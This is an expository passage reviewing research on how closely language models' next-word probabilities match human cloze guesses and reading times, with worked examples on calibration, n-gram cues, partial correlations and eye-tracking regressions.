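Jacobs and Grobol tested this by renormalising, which means dividing the model's probability for each human answer by the total for all the human answers to that sentence. If "hive" has a probability of 0.10 and all the human answers together have 0.40, the renormalised value for "hive" is 0.25. Words such as "black" then drop out of the comparison. The slope barely changed, from 0.244 to 0.252, and the model still gave most answers too little probability.

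After renormalising, both sets of probabilities add up to one in each sentence, so if the model gives some answers less than their share, it must give others more. Jacobs and Grobol did see signs of a slight excess for the most common answers. The remaining difference is therefore in how the model divides probability among the words that people gave. The rank correlations of Jacobs and colleagues support this, since they too compared only the human answers.

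### Calibration and order

A language model is usually called well calibrated if words it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be the next word 70% of the time. A model could meet this standard perfectly even if its probabilities didn't match the spread of answers that people give. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) tested for that match, and GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all did fairly poorly. Expected calibration error, a widely used score, failed to reveal the problem.

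If a model's only fault is that its probabilities are too evenly spread, there is a simple repair called temperature. Before applying softmax, the researcher divides every score by a number *T*. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that they add up to one. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. With T = 0.5, each probability is squared:

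| Word | Probability | Squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Raising probabilities to the same positive power changes their values but not their order.

Changing the temperature can close even a large gap between a model's probabilities and people's guesses, but lowering it reliably raises only the word the model already ranks first. Suppose a model gives people's favourite word 0.25 and fifteen other words 0.05 each. A temperature of about 0.42 raises the favourite to 0.75. Now suppose the favourite has 0.25, a rival has 0.45 and six other words have 0.05 each. A temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, lowers the favourite to 0.22 because probability shifts to the rival.

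The model gives an average probability of 0.25 to words that 75% of people guess. Every such word could have a probability near 0.25, which would be a pure calibration problem. Or a third of them could have 0.75 and the rest almost nothing, so that the model agrees perfectly with people on some sentences and not at all on others. The wide scatter that Jacobs and colleagues found suggests a mixture of the two.

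Miscalibration therefore describes the shortfall well in sentences where the model already ranks people's favourite word first. It doesn't explain the sentences where the model ranks another word first, which made up 72% of the total for Pythia-160M. Some of those other words could not have ended the sentence, and a larger model would probably do better. But the rank correlation for Pythia-2.8B was still below 0.5 when the comparison included only the words people had given, and changing the temperature would not affect that figure. First-token scoring and noise in the rare answers explain some of the remaining mismatch, and the rest is a real difference in which words the model and people expect most.

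A newer model and a more elaborate set-up can bring the spread of answers closer to the human one. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They prompted it to imitate the variety of answers people would give and set the temperature to 1.5 to make rare words more likely. Its entropies were closer to the human ones than those of the other models they tested, which included GPT-2 and Llama 2, but the result depended heavily on the prompt's wording and on whether they read the probabilities directly or sampled answers. They concluded that the models' distributions are not interchangeable with human ones. Matching entropy is also a weak test of agreement, because entropy doesn't depend on which words the answers are. For example, swapping the probabilities of "hive" (0.19) and "swarm" (0.43) would leave the entropy unchanged.

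### When averages agree and individual items do not

A model can match people well on average while failing on individual sentences. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) studied this with reference games, a standard task for testing how people choose and interpret words. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. In the production condition, a participant has to describe the blue circle in one word. "Circle" is the best choice, or target, because it fits only that object. "Blue" is a competitor, because it also fits the blue square. In the interpretation condition, a participant reads "blue" and has to work out which object the speaker meant. The target is the blue square, since someone who meant the circle could have written "circle".

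Franke and colleagues made 100 such items that differed in their colours, shapes, textures and order of presentation. They described the items in text so that people and models had the same material. Each of the 302 participants completed two items in each condition. The researchers calculated probabilities from GPT-3.5's scores for every answer option.

They also tested the Rational Speech Act model, a short set of equations for this kind of reasoning. It starts from a literal listener, who hears "blue" and gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. A speaker then chooses words in proportion to how well the literal listener would do with them. For the blue circle, "circle" would succeed with probability 1 and "blue" with probability 1/2, so the speaker says "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker says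 each half of the time. Finally, a second listener uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the word to the object. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

The model makes the same prediction for every item with this structure, whatever the colours and shapes. GPT-3.5 gives different probabilities for each item, so a researcher who wants a prediction for the whole condition has to combine them. Franke and colleagues tried three methods. One averages the raw scores before converting them to probabilities, and another converts the scores first and then averages the probabilities. The third, winner-takes-all, picks the highest-scoring option for each item and counts how often each type of option wins.

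The researchers tested the fit by simulating new data from each fitted model and checking whether the real data looked typical of the simulated data. The table gives the resulting probabilities. A value below 0.05 means the fitted model rarely produces data like the real choices.

| Prediction | Production | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, item by item | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, average of scores | 0.49 | 0.00 |
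| GPT-3.5, average of probabilities | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, winner-takes-all | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Rational Speech Act model, item by item | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Rational Speech Act model, whole condition | 0.50 | 0.51 |

GPT-3.5 did not fit people's choices at the item level in either condition. At the condition level, only winner-takes-all fitted them in both conditions. This is odd, because winner-takes-all assumes that everyone chooses the same option for a given item, and people clearly did not.

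Suppose that 80% of people choose the target on each of 100 items, and that the model's highest-scoring option is the target on 80 of those items. Both averages are 80%, but on the other 20 items the model chooses an option that most people rejected. Franke and colleagues concluded that such a model seems to be "right for the wrong reasons".

Six versions of Llama 2 gave similar results, and none fitted the human choices item by item. Winner-takes-all fitted the production condition for five of the six versions, but the interpretation condition for only one.

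The successes at the condition level are weaker evidence than they appear. Each prediction has two adjustable numbers per condition, one for how strongly people favour the better option and one for how often they answer at random. The data for each condition are three shares (target, competitor and everything else) that add up to one, so only two of them are independent. Franke and colleagues acknowledge that the Rational Speech Act model and the winner-takes-all method could therefore fit almost any result in which the target is the most common choice and the competitor comes second. They reduced this problem by assuming in advance that extreme values of the adjustable numbers were unlikely.

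The Rational Speech Act model's item-level success may also partly reflect small samples. With 302 participants each answering two items per condition, each item received only about six answers. The model predicts no differences between items, so it would pass if six answers were too few to reveal any. But the samples were large enough to rule out GPT-3.5, which predicted large differences that did not appear in people's choices.

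### From a mismatch to "wrong reasons"

Franke and colleagues and Jacobs and colleagues mean different things by "reasons". Franke and colleagues mean the item-level predictions that go into a condition-level average, and their data show directly that those predictions are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues mean the processes that produce the probabilities, but their data show only that the probabilities differ.

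Like the beekeeper and the city dweller, a model and a person can use the same process and still arrive at different probabilities. This could happen if the model learned from different material than people did, or if people's answers don't accurately reflect what they expect. Smith and Levy (2011) found evidence of both problems in *Cloze but no cigar*, before any of these models existed.

Researchers took 300 four-word sentence openings from a trillion words of web text, counted which words followed each one, and then asked 134 students to continue the same openings.

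| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key ... | role | 94% | 42% |
| After a cup of ... | coffee | 39.6% | 28% |
| | tea | 39.1% | 61% |
| In the winter and ... | spring | 66% | 40% |
| | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| | fall | 2.3% | 19% |
| It usually takes the ... | form | 34% | 1.5% |
| | cake | none | 8.3% |

The correlation between the two sets of shares, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.52 with counts from the web and 0.59 with counts from books. Neither figure involves a language model, but a model that had learned its training text perfectly would reproduce such counts, and so would disagree with people about as much as the counts do. The sentences and scales differ from those of Jacobs and Grobol, so these correlations are not strictly comparable with theirs. Still, a correlation of about 0.5 with human answers is roughly what we should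 expect from a system that has learned accurately from text, whatever process it uses.

Smith and Levy also found that students' answers were more evenly spread than the text counts, and favoured words that were familiar, concrete or associated with a word in the opening. For example, "fall" seldom follows "winter and" in text, because people normally write "fall and winter", but "winter" brings "fall" to mind.

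Some of the mismatch between models' probabilities and people's answers may come from the cloze task. Smith and Levy call it an "offline, untimed, and rather unnatural task", since participants have time to reflect and can choose an answer for many reasons. Nair and Oh share this concern. If cloze answers don't accurately reflect people's expectations, a model that matches those expectations could still fail to predict the answers.

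The task does not seem to explain everything, however. In a second experiment, Smith and Levy measured how long 38 students took to read sentences with the same openings. Cloze probabilities predicted reading times even after controlling for the web counts, whereas the counts added nothing beyond cloze. So at least some of the ways people's answers depart from the text also affect their reading. The result is provisional, because when Smith and Levy added controls for word properties such as familiarity, the cloze effect held with the web counts but was no longer statistically significant with the book counts.

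These findings make a mismatch with people's guesses weaker evidence that a model works differently from people. Suppose a model that worked exactly as people do would still fail the sentence-by-sentence comparison with probability 0.8, because it had learned from web pages and didn't need to end the sentence, while a model that worked differently would fail with probability 0.95. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought it 20% likely that a model worked as people do should lower that only to about 17% after seeing it fail.

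The mismatch is much stronger evidence against using a model as a substitute for participants, since that use depends on the probabilities. A researcher who picked sentences by their Pythia probabilities would often be wrong about which word people guess most often, whether the cause was the training text or the mechanism. To support the claim that the model predicts words for the wrong reasons, the researcher would also have to identify something that the model relies on and people do not, such as the frequency of a word or short phrase, and show that it produces the errors.

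### Training a model towards human answers

A mismatch that comes from the training text should shrink if the model is also trained on people's guesses. Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, tried this with the Provo Corpus, which has about 40 guesses at the next word for each of some 2,700 points in its texts. They first measured how far several models' predictions were from the human guesses, using relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

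| Model | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 |
| XLNet | 2.39 |
| Transformer-XL | 3.27 |
| LSTM | 3.74 |
| 5-gram model | 3.89 |

The 5-gram model uses only counts of sequences of up to five words. The LSTM is a small network of an older design. Eisape and colleagues gave the LSTM further training in which it had to reduce a weighted sum of two quantities:

α × (distance from the human answers) + (1 − α) × (surprisal of the word that actually came next)

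The model learns only from the text when α = 0 and only from the human answers when α = 1. They trained it on 54 of the 55 texts and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this for every text and for 21 values of α. On the texts left out, the distance fell from 3.8 with α = 0 to 3.6 with α = 0.65. Training on the human answers alone worked less well than this mixture, so the actual next words were still useful. The model's surprisal also became a better predictor of reading times. Later work, including *Learning to vary* (2025), has continued to train models to reproduce the variety of human answers.

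The improvement was small. Even without training on human answers, GPT-2's predictions were much closer to people's than the retrained LSTM's were. But Eisape and colleagues had fewer than 2,700 examples, compared with about 100 million words in the LSTM's original training, and the gain carried over to texts outside those examples. So at least part of the mismatch depends on a model's training data, and further training can reduce it.

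Such training also makes any later match weaker evidence of how the model works, because once developers have adjusted a model to agree with people's answers, we would expect it to agree on similar sentences whatever its process. Testing on unseen texts rules out that the model simply stored the answers, but it may still have learned to favour the kinds of words people tend to give, such as common ones. Eisape and colleagues found some sign of this. The model's probabilities followed word frequency more closely as they gave more weight to the human answers.

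## How much of the match comes from frequency, word sequences and association

The main candidates for the wrong reasons behind a model's agreement with people are shallow cues, which help to predict a word without representing the sentence's structure or meaning. Three of them are easy to measure:

- **Frequency** is how often a word occurs in a large body of text, whatever comes before it.
- **N-gram statistics** are counts of short word sequences, such as how often "hive" follows "encountering a". The *n* is the number of words in the sequence, including the last one.
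- **Word association** is how close a word is in meaning to the words in the context, regardless of their order. "Hive" is close to "bees", for example.

The researcher builds a predictor from each cue alone, correlates it with the model's probabilities and with people's answers, and finally estimates how well the model and people would still agree if the cue had the same value for every word. If the agreement disappears, the cue may account for all of it, but if most of the agreement remains, its main source is something else.

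### Scoring a word with a 5-gram

A 5-gram predictor takes the number of times a word follows the last four words of the context and divides it by the number of times those four words occur. Most five-word sequences never occur, however, even in a huge body of text. A simple remedy, which the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* describes under its usual name of "stupid backoff", is to drop the earliest word and try again, multiplying the score by 0.4 each time:

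S(w | last four words) = count(last four words + w) / count(last four words), if the whole sequence occurs

S(w | last four words) = 0.4 × S(w | last three words), if it does not

If even the last word pair is missing, the score falls back on the word's frequency. The table shows the procedure with invented counts for two endings of "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...".

| Context | Times it occurs | Followed by "hive" | Followed by "bear" |
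|---|---|---|---|
| and feared encountering a | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| feared encountering a | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| encountering a | 5,000 | 2 | 50 |

The model backs off twice for both words. The score for "hive" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/5,000, or 0.000064, and the score for "bear" is 0.0016, which is 25 times as high. "Bees" comes five words before the blank, so it has no effect on either score. The scores of all possible words can add up to more than one, so they are not probabilities, but they can still rank the words.

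### Holding the 5-gram score constant

Jacobs and Grobol computed these scores from English Wikipedia for the answers that Peelle and colleagues had collected, and compared them with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They reported these rank correlations:

| | People | Pythia | 5-gram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.375 | | |
| 5-gram score | 0.177 | 0.483 | |
| Frequency | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.445 |

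The models follow the 5-gram scores much more closely than people do. To find out whether this explains why models and people agree, we can calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two things with a third held constant:

r(people, model | 5-gram) = (r_pm − r_p5 × r_m5) / √((1 − r_p5²)(1 − r_m5²))

Here *p* stands for people, *m* for the model and *5* for the 5-gram score. The product r_p5 × r_m5 is the correlation we would expect between people and the model if the 5-gram score were the only thing connecting them. It comes to 0.177 × 0.483, or 0.085, far below the 0.375 that Jacobs and Grobol observed. The full calculation is

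(0.375 − 0.085) / √(0.969 × 0.767) = 0.290 / 0.862 = 0.34

Holding the 5-gram score constant lowers the correlation only from 0.375 to 0.34, so 5-gram scores explain little of the agreement. The correlation is 0.38 with frequency held constant and 0.33 with both held constant.

The analysis includes only words that at least one person gave, which may help explain the near-zero correlation between frequency and people's answers. A very rare word may never come to anyone's mind, so frequency could affect which words people think of without affecting which of those words is the most popular.

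The same correlations can also tell us about the disagreements. Suppose we put both rankings on a common scale and subtract people's from the model's. The difference is large and positive when the model ranks a word much higher than people do. Its correlation with the 5-gram score is

(0.483 − 0.177) / √(2 − 2 × 0.375) = 0.27

The models tend to overrate words that complete a common sequence, which is some evidence that they predict human-like words for the wrong reasons. But a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the disagreements, so most of the disagreements must have other causes.

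### How far to trust the result

The correlation of 0.375 is lower than others for the same sentences. Jacobs and Grobol's best model reached 0.485, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found 0.452 for Pythia-160M. Jacobs and Grobol do not explain the lower figure, but it probably combines models of all sizes, including small ones that fit people's answers poorly. The correlation of 0.483 with 5-gram scores also lies between their figures for small and large models. The conclusion changes little if we instead use a correlation of 0.485 between people and the model, and 0.44 between the largest model and the 5-gram score, which give a partial correlation of 0.46.

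More seriously, the 5-gram score may be a poor measure of what a system could learn from word sequences. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days and correlate at 0.49. Controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat lowers the correlation only to 0.33, which could wrongly suggest that ice cream contributes to the deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature lowers it to −0.02.

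Random error in the 5-gram scores would have a similar effect, but it would have to be very large to explain the result. If half of the variation in the scores were random, the true correlations would be about 0.25 with people and 0.68 with the model, and the partial correlation would still be 0.29.

The scores could also be systematically wrong, because Wikipedia is only a small part of Pythia's training data and a four-word window leaves out much of the sentence. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a predictor without a fixed window. It finds the longest stretch of text leading up to the blank that also occurs in the training data, then counts what came next. They tested it on documents held out from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram predictor that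 used the same data. When it could match at least 15 tokens of context, the figure was above 75%.

Such a predictor might account for more of the agreement between models and people. For the partial correlation to fall to zero, the product of its correlations with people and with the model would have to be 0.375, for example if each were about 0.61. That is well above 0.177 and 0.483, though perhaps achievable. Smith and Levy's web counts correlated at 0.52 with students' answers, but those counts covered each full four-word opening. Peelle's sentences are longer and rarely appear in ordinary text, which limits how much of each one a longer window could match.

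The 5-gram test also provides almost no evidence about association. A program that raised the probability of every bee-related word after "bees" appeared would favour "hive", and holding the 5-gram score constant would not remove that effect.

### Larger models and text without duplicates

The correlation between models' predictions and 5-gram scores weakens as models grow. Jacobs and Grobol found a rank correlation of 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Over the same range, the models' agreement with people generally improved. If 5-gram statistics were the main source of that agreement, we would expect it to fall too.

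EleutherAI also trained a second set of Pythia models on the same collection of text with duplicate documents removed. Models have more chances to memorise the exact wording of passages that are repeated many times. Removing the duplicates lowered the correlation with 5-gram scores, especially in small models, and usually improved the match with people's rankings. This comparison is closer to an experiment than comparing models of different sizes, because only the training text changes. The result suggests that memorised sequences make a model less like people in this task. However, removing duplicates also changes the mix of topics and styles in the text, which could partly explain the improvement.

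### Comparing which words go together

Jacobs and Grobol also asked whether models and people treat the same words as alternatives. "Bee" and "moth" are close for people if people often give both in response to the same sentences. A model might also group the two words together, even if it predicted them for different sentences than people did.

Their first analysis relied only on such co-occurrences among the 40 most common answers to each sentence. The resulting similarities correlated strongly between people and every model, and more strongly for larger models. The second used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. For each word, Jacobs and Grobol averaged its embeddings across all the sentences that people had completed with it, and did the same for the sentences that a model had completed with it. They then found each word's nearest neighbours in the two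 sets. The five nearest neighbours of "bee" were:

| Source of the answers | Nearest neighbours of "bee" |
|---|---|
| People | moth, mosquito, spider, bug, bird |
| Pythia-160M | moth, insect, bug, spider, mouse |
| Pythia-2.8B | moth, mosquito, insect, bug, spider |

Overlap is the number of neighbours two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Pythia-160M's list shares three of seven words with the human list, an overlap of 43%, and Pythia-2.8B's shares four of six, or 67%. With 20 neighbours for each word, the average overlap was 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Both figures correspond to about 13 shared neighbours out of 20.

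The difference of about one percentage point was statistically significant, but larger models had no significant advantage with shorter lists of neighbours. The embedding analysis therefore gives little support to Jacobs and Grobol's conclusion that larger models match people better in meaning. The test is also lenient. Pythia-2.8B supplied the embeddings for every set of answers, so "moth" would probably be near "bee" whoever gave the two words. A useful baseline would be the overlap that remains after shuffling the answers among the sentences.

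### Which cues models pick up during training

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested 1,418 saved stages of Pythia and other models on words from web sentences that none of the models had seen. They estimated each word's log-probability from a weighted sum of three cues:

log P_model(w | c) ≈ a + b₁ × log frequency(w) + b₂ × log 5-gram score(w | c) + b₃ × similarity(w, c)

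The 5-gram counts came from large collections of training text, including the Pile. The similarity measure compared the word's vector with the average vector of the words before it. A word's vector is a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.

The influence of the three cues changed in the same order in every model. Frequency and similarity gained influence together early in training. Frequency then lost influence as the 5-gram score gained it, and later the influence of all three levelled off. When Michaelov and colleagues examined each sequence length separately, they found that the models' predictions resembled the statistics of word pairs first, then of three-word sequences, and so on up to five. Similarity influenced predictions throughout training, even with the other two cues held constant.

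When frequency had the most influence, the three cues together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability, depending on the model. The share then fell, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but after the first few steps of training it never dropped below half.

Any good predictor gives "the" a higher probability than "cassowary" in most places, so its probabilities correlate with word frequency whatever method it uses. The parser from the earlier example would also produce probabilities that correlate with n-gram counts, because grammatical sentences contain common sequences. These figures therefore do not show that at least half of a model's processing is shallow. A fair comparison would apply the same equation to human expectations, but cloze answers are too sparse to measure those expectations for most words in ordinary text.

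The unexplained part is hard to interpret too. The larger models improved on tests of knowledge and grammar while the three cues were explaining less of their predictions. Michaelov and colleagues take this to suggest that these models had begun to use more complex information. But the equation includes no sequences longer than five words, and its measure of similarity ignores word order and gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Some of the unexplained part could therefore come from longer memorised sequences or subtler associations.

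Michaelov and colleagues found that the weight on the 5-gram score was higher in larger models, which seems to contradict Jacobs and Grobol. The likely explanation is backoff. Few five-word sequences from Peelle's sentences can be common in Wikipedia, so many of Jacobs and Grobol's scores probably came from sequences of two or three words. Both papers found that larger models move away from those shorter sequences.

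### Where a shallow cue improves the match

Language models seem to match human reading better when their predictions are based on short word sequences. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) compared eye-tracking records from the Provo Corpus with surprisal computed directly from n-gram counts in six large collections of text. Surprisal based on word frequency or word pairs generally correlated most strongly with reading times, and the correlations grew weaker as the sequences lengthened from three to five words.

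They then tested saved training stages of three language model families: Pythia, Gemstone and an open copy of GPT-2. At each stage, they correlated the model's surprisal with word-pair surprisal and, separately, with reading times. These two correlations rose and fell together across stages. For first-pass duration, the correlation between them was 0.97 to 0.99 in every family, both in Provo and in a second dataset from 14 people who read a novel.

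The correlation of 0.99 is calculated across models, so it does not mean that word pairs explain nearly all of the variation in reading times. Training checkpoints of the same model are also closely related, so any property that peaked at the same point in training would produce a similar correlation. Word frequency is one candidate, but in Pythia its correlations for first-pass duration were only 0.74 in Provo and 0.38 in the novel. In the Gemstone models, frequency did about as well as word pairs, so those results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

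Michaelov and Levy suggest that readers rely on short sequences because they have so little time. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word and need over 100 milliseconds to prepare each eye movement. Michaelov and Levy estimate that readers start preparing to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after first looking at the word before it. The N400 to that earlier word may still be under way, so readers often cannot have worked out its full meaning in context. But recognising the last word or two is enough for an n-gram prediction.

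Levy argued earlier that a richer process could also produce a correlation with word pairs. That argument is weaker here, because the models that had moved furthest beyond short sequences fitted reading times worse. Even so, Michaelov and Levy do not claim that n-grams explain all effects of context on reading. At their best, the language models fitted reading times slightly better than raw n-gram counts did, possibly because the models estimate rare sequences better or because readers also respond to associations between words.

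Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, compared Pythia's surprisal with reading times from four datasets and with data from nine studies of the N400, a brain response. Over the first 2 billion tokens of training, the fit to reading times improved, while the fit to the N400 stayed poor. After that, more training and more parameters made the fit to reading times worse and the fit to the N400 better. Larger models also match people better in the cloze task, and they depend less on short word sequences there.

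A researcher could therefore call the same small model more or less human-like than a large one, depending on whether the evidence came from eye movements, brain responses or written answers. Whether a shallow cue counts as a wrong reason depends on whether people use it in the same task. In the cloze task, where they have time to think, people follow 5-gram scores much less than the models do. When reading, they may depend on short word sequences because their eyes have to move on. A small Pythia model can match readers by using the same cue, but it isn't under time pressure and probably depends on short sequences because it has too few parameters to learn much else.

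## Why model probabilities predict reading times better than people's own guesses

Surprisal from a language model often predicts reading times better than cloze probabilities do, even though cloze probabilities come from people's own guesses and the model is trained on web pages. Researchers did not always find this. In Smith and Levy's 2011 experiment, counts from web text added nothing to what students' guesses already predicted.

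Even a small language model can predict reading times better than people's guesses do. Hofmann, Remus and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Explain Word Reading Times Better Than Empirical Predictability*, trained three simple models on film subtitles. The trigram model uses counts of three-word sequences. The topic model favours words that tend to occur in the same documents as the earlier words. The recurrent network, an older kind of neural network, processes a sentence one word at a time. They correlated each predictor with the average first-pass reading time for words in 48 English and 144 German sentences. The correlations are negative because people spend less time on predictable words.

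| Predictor | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze probability | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Trigram model | −0.51 | −0.49 |
| Topic model | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| Recurrent network | −0.55 | −0.51 |
| Word frequency | −0.62 | −0.49 |

Word frequency, which ignores context, was the best predictor of reading times in English. The models' probabilities also correlate more strongly with frequency than cloze probabilities do, so part of their advantage doesn't come from predicting words from context. With frequency held constant, the trigram correlations shrink to about −0.10 in English and −0.23 in German, and the cloze correlations to −0.03 and −0.11. The trigram model still predicts reading times better, but its advantage is much smaller in English, where the cloze probabilities came from only 20 people.

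### How to compare two predictors

Researchers usually account for frequency and similar influences with a regression, an equation that predicts each reading time from several properties of the word at once. Nair and Oh's baseline regression includes the word's length in characters, its position in the sentence, its frequency and an adjustment for each reader's overall speed. For eye tracking, it also includes whether the reader's eyes stopped on the preceding word. They then add cloze surprisal, GPT-2 surprisal or both, and measure how much the predictions improve.

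The measure of improvement is log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the regression gives to the reading times that people actually produced. Suppose a reader spends 300 milliseconds on a word, and that the regression expects times to vary around its prediction with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. Apart from a constant, the log likelihood is

−(actual time − predicted time)² / (2 × 100²)

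If the baseline predicts 250 milliseconds, this comes to −0.125. If adding surprisal moves the prediction to 270, it rises to −0.045, a gain of 0.08.

Adding a predictor to a regression almost always improves the fit to the data used to estimate it, even if the predictor is pure noise. Nair and Oh therefore divide the reading times into ten parts, estimate the regression on nine, and calculate the log likelihood on the tenth. They repeat this until they have tested on every part.

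The gains are much smaller than in the example. When Nair and Oh first added cloze surprisal to the baseline, using about half of their roughly 439,000 reading times, the log likelihood rose by about 150 in total, or 0.0007 per reading time. How long one person looks at one word depends on many other things, so a predictor can clearly beat its rival and still explain very little of how people read.

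Nair and Oh test whether one predictor contains all the useful information in the other by comparing a regression that uses both with regressions that use only one. If adding GPT-2 surprisal to cloze surprisal helps, but adding cloze surprisal to GPT-2 surprisal does not, then GPT-2 surprisal already contains the useful information in people's guesses.

Words that nobody guessed need special treatment, since a probability of zero has infinite surprisal. Nair and Oh give every word a small probability by adding to both parts of the fraction:

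P(w | c) = (number of answers that were w + 1) / (N + V)

*N* is the number of answers, and *V* is a constant set to 200. With 40 answers, a word that nobody gave has a probability of 1/240. They tried 36 combinations of a value for *V* and a transformation of the probabilities, and kept the one that fitted reading times best, which used the square of surprisal. This made the comparison with GPT-2 fairer to the human guesses.

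### GPT-2 against the guesses

One of the four datasets comes from *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* (Brothers and Kuperberg, 2021), which used sentences written to make the same word highly, moderately or barely predictable. Another is the Provo Corpus, and the other two are the UCL datasets, which use sentences from online novels, chosen to contain only common words. In all four, one group of people guessed the words and a different group had their reading timed.

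| Dataset | Readers | Answers per word | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brothers and Kuperberg | 216 | about 90 | self-paced reading |
| Provo | 84 | about 40 | first-pass and go-past duration |
| UCL, self-paced | 117 | about 80 | self-paced reading |
| UCL, eye tracking | 48 | about 80 | first-pass and go-past duration |

On all four eye-tracking measures, adding GPT-2 surprisal to cloze surprisal improved the predictions, but adding cloze surprisal to GPT-2 surprisal did not. On the two self-paced reading measures, neither predictor was significantly better than the other, and neither predicted the times very well. Shain and colleagues, using a more flexible kind of regression, had also found that GPT-2 predicted first-pass and go-past durations in Provo better than cloze did.

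GPT-2 may predict reading times better than people's guesses because its probabilities are closer to readers' expectations, or only because it provides a more precise number for each word. To find out why, Nair and Oh altered GPT-2's probabilities in three ways, each of which removed something that cloze probabilities lack.

### Giving GPT-2 the limits of a cloze study

The most direct alteration treats GPT-2 as if it were a group of participants. For each context, Nair and Oh drew as many words at random from GPT-2's distribution as there were human answers. They then discarded the original probabilities and recalculated them from the counts, with the same formula as for people:

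P_sampled(w | c) = (number of samples that were w + 1) / (N + V)

The table shows how this affects three words when *N* is 40 and *V* is 200. The probabilities are invented, and the counts are the most likely ones.

| GPT-2 probability | Surprisal | Count in 40 samples | New probability | New surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 bits | 10 | 11/240 | 4.4 bits |
| 0.004 | 8.0 bits | 0 | 1/240 | 7.9 bits |
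| 0.00004 | 14.6 bits | 0 | 1/240 | 7.9 bits |

The likely word still stands out from the other two, but the 6.6-bit difference between the unlikely words disappears. A word with a probability of 0.004 will be missing from 85% of such samples, so it usually looks no more predictable than a word that is a hundred times less likely.

For the second alteration, Nair and Oh grouped GPT-2's vocabulary into 80 clusters of words with similar embeddings and gave each word the total probability of its cluster. If "couch" has a probability of 0.06, "sofa" 0.02 and "chair" 0.04, and these are the only likely words in their cluster, all three now have 0.12. GPT-2 can still predict that a word for furniture will come next, but not which one.

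The third alteration applies to words that occur fewer than ten times per million. Nair and Oh set the probabilities of these words to zero, rescaled the rest, and then gave every rare token the same tiny probability so that its surprisal would be finite. A rare token then has the same probability after "At the zoo we saw a" as after "She poured the".

All three alterations significantly worsened the fit to reading times. The fit worsened most for Provo, where cloze surprisal now improved on each altered version of GPT-2. It worsened less for the UCL eye-tracking data, partly because those sentences are made up of common words, which leave little for the rare-word alteration to change. The results were similar when Nair and Oh repeated the sampling or the clustering, and when they used up to 1,000 clusters.

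The losses from clustering and from removing rare words are hard to interpret, because almost any damage to a good predictor should make it predict worse. The clusters are also very broad. With roughly 50,000 tokens in 80 clusters, the average cluster has over 600 members, and one of them included "leg", "heart", "tongue" and "lung". Clustering removes the distinction between "leg" and "lung" as well as the one between "couch" and "sofa", so the result does not establish that readers expect "couch" more than "sofa". A comparison with random clusters would show how much of the loss comes from merging words that are similar in meaning.

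The sampling result is more informative because it gives GPT-2 the same limit that the human data already have. The original comparison used GPT-2's full distribution but only a few dozen draws from people's. When GPT-2 was limited to the same number of draws, people's guesses predicted reading times at least as well as GPT-2's, and in Provo they contained information about reading that GPT-2's did not. GPT-2's lead in the original comparison is therefore poor evidence that it predicts words as readers do.

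Nair and Oh infer that cloze probabilities might predict reading times better if they were based on many more answers. That is plausible, but more answers would only make the estimates more precise, and people would still answer at their own pace. Nair and Oh suggest putting participants under time pressure, which should reduce the influence of conscious reflection.

If a participant wrote "couch", a reader might also find "sofa" easier to read, even if nobody wrote it. Nair and Oh therefore also scored each word by the GPT-2 probabilities of people's answers, weighted by how similar each answer was to the word. These scores predicted reading times poorly, whether the answers came from people or from GPT-2, so simply counting answers remains a reasonable way to turn guesses into probabilities.

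### Do readers make such fine distinctions?

GPT-2's small probabilities help predict reading times, but this does not show that readers' expectations are as fine-grained. A reader may have no expectations about two very unlikely words and still slow down more on the one that is harder to connect with the rest of the sentence. If GPT-2 also gives that word a lower probability, its surprisal will predict the delay, even though the reader's difficulty began only once the word appeared.

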